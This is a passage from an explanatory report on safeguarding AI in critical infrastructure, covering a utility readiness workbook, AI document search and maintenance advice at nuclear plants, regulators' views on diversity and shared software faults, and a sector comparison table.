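The upstream checks are in the third step, which lists three warning signs: essential data that would take more than six months to collect, data that are less than 80% complete, and data whose accuracy nobody has checked. The 80% threshold is a reasonable way to screen out hopeless projects, but meeting it does little to show that a system is safe. Storm readings make up only 0.11% of the waterworks' records, so a dataset could be 99% complete and contain no storms.

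In the workbook's running example, an unnamed utility wanted an AI to help plan outages. At the third step, the utility found that its data were scattered across several systems in inconsistent formats, and that company agreements did not permit the ChatGPT-based tool it had in mind. It fixed both problems before writing any code. The example shows that the questions can prevent expensive mistakes in a project, but it does not show that they make the finished system safer.

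The fifth step sorts safeguards into engineering, operational and governance controls. The web version, Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, classifies fail-safes, redundancy and manual overrides as engineering controls, monitoring and incident response as operational controls, and supplier oversight as part of governance. Controls should be more rigorous where the consequences are more serious. The tool uses questions instead of a prescribed list, so two operators with the same risk could reach different answers.

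"Engineering controls" is a broader term here than Bochman's "engineered controls", because it includes manual overrides, which need an alert person, and redundancy, which may be two copies of the same program. An operator using the workbook should therefore mark which safeguards would still work if all the software failed. The operator should also consider physical limits before the fourth step, because they may affect which pump or valve to buy.

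### Present uses of AI in nuclear power

A reactor's protection system inserts control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat. This heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and roughly 0.5% a day later. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is about 15 megawatts, so the plant needs working pumps, water and electricity long after shutdown.

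Nuclear plants mostly use AI for tasks other than controlling the plant, such as searching documents, sorting staff reports of faults and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. In November 2024, the Californian utility PG&E announced that its Diablo Canyon plant would use a generative AI tool to search the plant's records. A wrong search result from such a tool can affect the reactor only if somebody acts on it.

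But these uses can weaken the protection indirectly. An assistant might retrieve an old procedure for testing a backup pump, and staff who followed it might leave a valve closed. A maintenance model might recommend testing the pump every two years instead of every year, which would roughly double the average chance that it has a hidden fault when the plant needs it. If the same model advises on all the backup pumps, one error could affect them all.

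The plant can limit the assistant to current, approved documents and have staff work from those documents rather than from the assistant's summaries. An engineer should review any advice to postpone a test on safety equipment.

### What the nuclear regulators have said

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It proposes managing an AI's risk according to how serious its failure would be and how much the AI can do without a person. Because an AI component's failure rate is hard to establish, the regulators want the surrounding system to keep the plant safe when the AI is wrong.

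Part of the difficulty is the number of trials needed. As with the dosing model, showing by testing alone that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands would take about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure. With conventional equipment, engineers can add evidence from the failure rates of its parts and from an analysis of its logic. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and its logic is hard to analyse.

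In the US regulator's 2024 gap assessment of where existing rules and guidance don't fit AI, Grosvenor and colleagues list several related problems, including conditions that differ from the training data, rare inputs, models that nobody can interpret, and the lack of a *test oracle*, an independent way to know the right answer to a test. They expect physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety.

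An AI's errors can still affect safety when the safety calculation leaves the AI out. Suppose a plant needs its protection system once a year and the system fails once in 10,000 demands, so an unprotected emergency occurs once in 10,000 years. If an AI took over normal control and raised demands to ten a year, such an emergency would occur once in 1,000 years. Demands are much easier to count than protection failures. Three years of operation without a demand would show, with 95% confidence, that demands occur less than about once a year, provided that conditions stay the same.

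The other concern is that protection channels running identical software can all fail at once. Suppose a reactor has four channels and shuts down when any two of them signal a shutdown. If each channel fails 1% of the time, independently, the chance that at least three fail together is about four in a million. But if all four run the same program, and a fault in it disables them all once in 1,000 demands, that fault is about 250 times more likely to prevent a shutdown than independent failures are, and adding a fifth channel with the same program would not reduce the risk from it.

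The established defence against shared faults is diversity, such as a second system with different hardware, logic and measurements. The US nuclear regulator has long required applicants to consider whether a shared software fault could disable their digital protection and, if so, to provide a different means of protection. AI makes diversity harder to judge because two models from different companies may have learned from the same records or simulator. A simple circuit that compares a temperature with a fixed limit avoids this problem because it is not trained on either.

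In 2026, the US nuclear regulator proposed rules for microreactors, known as Part 57, that anticipate autonomous operation. A full control-room staff would hardly be affordable for a small reactor at a remote site. Autonomous operation need not involve AI, since ordinary control programs can also run without an operator. If a manufacturer sold 50 identical microreactors with the same AI controller, a fault in a software update could reach all of them, so updating one reactor first would be a sensible precaution.

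Grosvenor and colleagues go further than these documents, writing in their summary that nuclear guidance now *requires* final decisions to rest on validated physics rather than AI. But the nuclear documents they cite are a gap assessment and a proposed rule, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that their sources do not form a single certification regime. Their own microreactor control design also bases final decisions on validated physics, but parts of it are still research targets.

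The table compares the sectors, with railways in two rows because interlocking protects against dispatching errors but not against missed obstacles.

| Sector | AI use | Upstream check | Downstream check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Dispatching advice | Plausible train, timetable and closure data | Limit on distance from the best plan; dispatcher and signaller; interlocking | Delays, deadlocks and hazards missing from the records |
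| Railways | Obstacle detection | Varied training data; different kinds of sensor; an alarm for unfamiliar scenes | Low speed, which limits the harm from a miss | An obstacle that every sensor or model misses |
| Water treatment | Chlorine dosing | Storms in the training data; checks on live readings; tests of each chlorine delivery | Pumps of limited capacity; a separate chlorine sensor that can close the outlet | A dose within the limits that is wrong for today's water |
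| Nuclear power | Document search and maintenance advice | Current, approved documents; reliable equipment records | Engineer's review; fixed test intervals; the reactor's protection system | One piece of bad advice that weakens several backups |
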